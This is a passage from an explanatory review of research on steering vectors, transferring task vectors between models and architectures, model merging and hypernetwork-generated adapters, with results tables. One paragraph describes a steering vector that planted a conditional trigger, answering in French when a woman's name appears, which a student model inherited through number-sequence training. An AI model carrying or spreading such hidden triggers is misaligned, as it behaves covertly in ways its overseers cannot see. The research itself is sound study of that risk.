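| Correct activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activations at the chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Each value is the gain in the probability margin of the right answer, divided by the reference gain. In Qwen, the vectors worked only when they were 77 times as large as the natural difference between the prompts, and in Llama, 26 times. So they didn't restore the activations the model has when it does the task normally. In Qwen, three other directions worked slightly better at the same size: another task's steering vector, the difference between the correct and shuffled versions of the same prompt, and an average of such differences from other prompts.

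In a further test, which comes close to changing the rule, the researchers kept the task but remapped the output labels so that a different label was correct. The unsteered models followed the new mapping, but the effect of steering did not reverse, so at least part of that effect was to push the models towards a particular label.

These results don't show that steering always works this way. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, and they tested averaged vectors. A set of vectors optimised across many layers, like the one for the image generators, might change the computation more.

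### What a constant shift can probably carry

Together these studies suggest a distinction, although no single experiment has tested it. Adding a constant vector can probably change how often or how readily a model does something it can already do, such as expressing doubt or going back over a solution. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that vectors raised or lowered both behaviors on 50 unseen problems. A vector can probably also make a model start a solution more productively, and if the underlying skill works on a new variant, the steered model should handle that variant too.

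Adding a constant vector can also make a behaviour conditional, if the model already detects the condition. Dubiński and colleagues used one to make a teacher answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on 4.5 million of the teacher's number sequences answered in French on up to 17% of such prompts and never on others, so the vector must have carried the condition as well as the language. The base model could presumably already recognise women's names and write French, so the vector only had to link the two.

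Adding a constant vector to the activations probably can't give a model a new procedure that its frozen layers don't already compute. The random function is the best example. The steering vector had 2,048 numbers and the function only 420, so the vector wasn't obviously too small, but it reached less than half of the teacher's R² and lost most of that when the inputs looked different. It still did better than a linear fit on familiar inputs, so there is no sharp line between what a vector can and can't do. The frozen layers contain many computations that an optimiser can combine into a partial substitute.

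This predicts that when the jack's value changes in the card game, a vector could help if it made the model reread the rule or check its sum. A vector optimised on finished formulas under one rule would more likely push the model towards the jack's old value.

The evidence for this limit on steering is weaker than the evidence for what steering can do. The vector that failed on shifted inputs was added at one layer and one token, while the sets of vectors that succeeded in mathematics and image generation covered many layers. A fairer test on the random-function task would add a vector at every layer, optimise the vectors together to match the teacher's predictions, and then add 0.5 to the inputs.

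## Can a weight change computed elsewhere replace training?

A weight change can carry a new procedure, which a constant vector probably can't, but it depends on the weights it was computed for. Adding a task vector to its own starting model only recreates the trained model, so the useful case is adding it to a different one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

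λ is the strength of the change. A model with only two weights, a and b, shows what can go wrong. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so it outputs abx. The task is to output 4x. Fine-tuning changes one such model's weights from (1, 1) to (2, 2), so the task vector is (1, 1). The table shows what happens when this vector is added at full strength to three models that all initially output x.

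| Starting weights | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | (2, 2) | 4x |
| (2, 0.5) | x | (3, 1.5) | 4.5x |
| (−1, −1) | x | (0, 0) | 0 |

All three models behaved identically before the change, but it nearly solves the task for the model at (2, 0.5) and ruins the one at (−1, −1). That model needs the opposite change because it stores the same function with the signs reversed. The change instead moves it to (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, so further training wouldn't help.

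*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) moved weight changes between versions of language models and found that this works best when the two versions are linearly connected, which roughly means that mixtures of their weights also work well. The example follows the same pattern. The model outputs 1.125x at the midpoint between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), but 0 at the midpoint between (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

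### Moving a change between versions of a model

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, tested how well a weight change produced by distillation transfers. They made a smaller student by removing every other layer from the base version of Qwen3-4B, then distilled the full model into it, first on ordinary text and then on worked mathematics. They added the resulting weight change to students made the same way from later versions of the model, including one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason at length. For comparison, they also distilled each of those students separately, so the experiment tests whether one outside update can replace another.

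The researchers transferred the weight change only between students of the same shape. The method yields models of many sizes only because they then swapped original layers back into the students.

For the Qwen versions, the transferred weight change did about as well as separate distillation on three mathematics tests. On two other tests, one of instruction following and one of general knowledge, it came close but did slightly worse in the reasoning versions. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of that loss to malformed tags around the model's reasoning, which interfere with the instruction-following grading. Transfer was less reliable in the Olmo and Llama families, especially on some of the tests outside mathematics.

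To explain the difference, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the moved change and the one that each version's own distillation produced. Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Versions | Cosine similarity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Olmo, instruction-tuned or able to switch long reasoning on and off | 0.73–0.75 | reliable |
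| Qwen and Olmo, tuned for long reasoning | 0.57–0.64 | partly reliable |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.30 | unreliable |

The two changes had nearly the same length in every case. If both have length 1 and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c), which is 0.71 when c is 0.75 and 1.18 when c is 0.30. Without the moved change, the distance would be 1. Adding it to the Llama student, where c was 0.30, therefore left the student further from its separately distilled weights than it was at the start, and the same would happen at any cosine below 0.5. But distance in weights is only a rough guide to behaviour. On mathematics, the moved change did better in Llama than a simpler way of reusing the base model's distillation.

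Zhou and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and it covers only seven models. The cosine is also of little use for prediction, because calculating it requires the same distillation run that the transfer is meant to avoid.

A further experiment shows the risk of judging a weight change only by the task it was trained on. The distillation loss includes a term that keeps the student's activations close to the original model's. When the researchers dropped this term from the mathematics phase, the transferred change improved on mathematics and matched separate distillation in all four Qwen versions tested, but it got worse overall on the tests outside mathematics.

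### Moving a change to another architecture

If the target model has wider layers, the matrices in the task vector don't fit. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, convert them with a method called THESEUS. They run the same inputs through both models and, for each layer, find the rotations that best map the source's activations onto the target's. The converted change is

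$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}$$

where τ_A is the source's change to the layer, and T_in and T_out are the rotations for the layer's inputs and outputs. In the two-weight example, the value between the two multiplications is x in the model at (1, 1) and −x in the model at (−1, −1), so the rotation there is −1. Applying it turns the change (1, 1) into (−1, −1), which is what the second model needs.

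Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, base their method on how a task vector forms. Each step of plain gradient descent changes a layer's weights by −ηgᵀx, where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output and η is the step size. They therefore align inputs with inputs, as THESEUS does, but align outputs by their gradients instead of their activations.

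Both groups tested image classifiers on eight datasets, including satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Here, "the trained model" means the target model after supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

| Source of the result | Target model | Untouched | Moved change | Fine-tuned | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinaldi and colleagues | same shape, other pretraining data | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 0.47 |
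| Rinaldi and colleagues | wider | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 0.34 |
| Rinaldi and colleagues | wider and deeper | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 0.32 |
| Son and colleagues | same shape, other pretraining data | 62.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 | 0.58 |
| Son and colleagues | wider | 57.7 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 0.54 |
| Son and colleagues | wider and deeper | 70.3 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 0.53 |

These weight changes recovered between a third and three fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. The source model had been fine-tuned on the same eight datasets, so the scores don't show whether the changes would recover as much of the gain on a new variant of a task.

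The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Rinaldi and colleagues tuned the strength λ on validation data and used up to 1,600 images to align the wider model, while Son and colleagues used a fixed strength and 100 images. When they ran THESEUS in their setup, it gained only 3.8 points on the wider model.

The choice of strength can also hide harm. Son and colleagues added a task vector, without alignment, to a model of the same shape pretrained on different data. Average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 54.2%, and accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 50.1% to 20.3%. This is the failure at (−1, −1) in a real model. Rinaldi and colleagues report a gain of 0.3 points in a very similar test, probably because their search could choose a strength close to zero.

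A transferred weight change may still reduce the training needed. Fine-tuning from Rinaldi and colleagues' converted change achieved in 50 steps what otherwise took 150. Zhou and colleagues saw no such benefit, because further distillation erased the differences between starting points.

### Similar shifts in behaviour

The right weight change differs between models, but its effect on behaviour may be much the same. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, tested this idea with six families of models that score how well an image matches a phrase. They fine-tuned each on eight image datasets and recorded the change in every score:

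$$D_{ij} = s_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i,p_j) - s_{\text{original}}(x_i,p_j)$$

where s is the score for image xᵢ and class name pⱼ. The table D has the same shape for every model, whatever its architecture, so tables from different models can be compared directly.

The tables of different models fine-tuned on the same dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for one model fine-tuned on different datasets. The two satellite datasets were an exception, at 0.57, which makes sense because their tasks are so alike.

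Park and Cho conclude that models change more similarly in behaviour than in weights. As evidence about weights, they report that copying unaligned weight changes between families with the same architecture had no effect, leaving average accuracy at 56.7%. They don't measure how similar the weight changes are, and this similarity has no clear definition for models of different shapes.

They then computed an edit to a target model's last layer that would reproduce another model's table of changes. This needs unlabelled images and class names from the task. When they combined two tasks from two other models, accuracy on these tasks rose by 18.1 and 11.6 points, 80% and 74% of the gain from using the target's own tables. That gain is smaller than the gain from full fine-tuning, which is the denominator in the recovered share.

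The researchers also fitted edits on two satellite datasets and tested them on a third, whose images and class names they had left out. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.1% with tables from another model and to 78.1% with the target's own, so the borrowed tables kept 74% of the gain. The agreement on the fitted datasets therefore carried over to new categories of satellite images. When the researchers reproduced the same tables with a LoRA change throughout the image encoder, the borrowed tables kept only 64% of the gain, mainly because the target's own tables worked better.

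### Merging models trained on separate tasks

Merging adds several task vectors to the model from which they all started:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i$$

Developers hope that a merged model can combine skills. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese. The proper comparison is a model trained on the coding and Japanese datasets together, which hasn't practised coding in Japanese either.

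Adding two weight changes doesn't simply add their effects. In the two-weight model at (1, 1), the change (1, 0) doubles the output and so does (0, 1), but together they quadruple it. Joint training would measure and correct any resulting error on the two original tasks, but merging has no such step. Changes can also cancel. If one task raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, the sum is 0.1, which may not work for either task. TIES, a common merging method, drops the smallest changes and, where the signs conflict, keeps only the changes whose sign has the larger total.

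In *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) tested merged models on new combinations, with joint training as one of the baselines. Each of 24 image models learned one category of object in one visual style, such as sketches of fruit. They then tested the merged models on each category in the other five styles, which gave 120 new combinations. In the language version, each model learned a different task in a different language, and they tested the merged models on the tasks in other languages.

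Tam and colleagues found that merging more models tended to lower scores on the trained tasks but raise them on unseen ones. In image classification, merged models that did better on the trained tasks also tended to do better on new combinations of them. In language, they tended to do worse on new combinations, so choosing a merged model by its score on the trained tasks could mean choosing one that combines them badly. They conclude that current merging methods often struggle with new combinations.

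Osial, Wójcik and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Source Knowledge Transfer by Model Merging*, cite these results as showing limited promise. Their own method merges existing weight changes and then fine-tunes a small part of the result on labelled examples of the new task, so it reduces the training needed but doesn't replace it. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several merging methods also use data from the combined task. The combined task is therefore no longer an unseen variant for those methods.

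Other studies test merged models on separate datasets. In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026), a TIES merge of five image models scored 79.6% on their five tasks and 52.5% on three others: traffic signs, handwritten digits and textures. The 52.5% doesn't by itself show that merging helped, because the base model can already classify images without fine-tuning. *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient* (2025) compared TIES with methods that preserve more of what is specific to each task. Those methods generally did better than basic merging on the merged tasks, but with one image model, all the existing methods of this kind scored below TIES on unseen tasks.

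### Adapters written by another network

A network can also compute a weight change directly from text. Such a network, called a hypernetwork, reads a task description or a document and writes a LoRA change, or adapter, for a language model. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

$$\Delta W_{i,m} = \Psi_\phi(\mathbf{x}, i, m)$$

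Here **x** is the text, i is the layer, m is the matrix within that layer, and φ is the hypernetwork's weights. During training, the developers insert the generated adapter into the frozen model and compute the SFT loss on examples of the task. They then pass the gradient back through the adapter to adjust φ. After training on many tasks, the hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a new task in a single pass.

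*LatentSkill* (2026) describes the main designs. Text-to-LoRA (2025) applies one small shared network to a representation of the task, the layer and the matrix. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) compresses a document with an encoder before generating the adapter. *vSFT* (2026) reports that later systems extend the idea to code repositories and agent skills, and lists instant adapters for unseen tasks among the approach's main advantages.

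An unseen task can still be very close to the training tasks. For a hypernetwork trained on many versions of the card game, a new value for the jack resembles changes seen in training, while Sokoban is a different task. The non-identifiability argument then applies to whole tasks, since the training loss does not constrain the adapter for Sokoban. The hypernetwork will produce an adapter for any description, so producing one is not evidence that the adapter works.

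Some of the evidence covers only tasks on which the hypernetwork was trained. On two such tasks in *HypeLoRA* (2026), the best generated adapters beat ordinary LoRA at judging whether sentences are grammatical, but ordinary LoRA did better at classifying film reviews. *SHINE* (2026), which proposes a more expressive design, argues that earlier hypernetworks could handle only simple tasks because their capacity was limited.

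*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that can produce many different adapters for the same task. It beat other methods in a larger share of subject areas as the tasks became more diverse, perhaps because a single fixed adapter can't suit very different tasks. But a count of wins doesn't show how quickly performance falls as new tasks become less like the training tasks. Measuring that would require sorting new tasks by their similarity to the training set and fine-tuning a separate adapter for each as a comparison. Making the hypernetwork forty times larger, with a billion weights, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 4.5 points with one generated adapter but by only 0.9 points with 64. A low score from a single adapter may therefore partly reflect a small hypernetwork.

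Generated adapters also have different weight patterns from trained ones. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters from *Doc-to-LoRA* and *SHINE* with adapters fine-tuned on the same kind of material. The fine-tuned adapters for different documents were almost at right angles to one another, while the generated ones were much more alike and concentrated in fewer directions. This may be because the hypernetwork makes much the same general change every time, such as making the model more likely to answer from a document, and adds a smaller change for the particular text. If so, the general change might work for documents like those the hypernetwork was trained on and fail for others, but the difference in weights alone can't show this.
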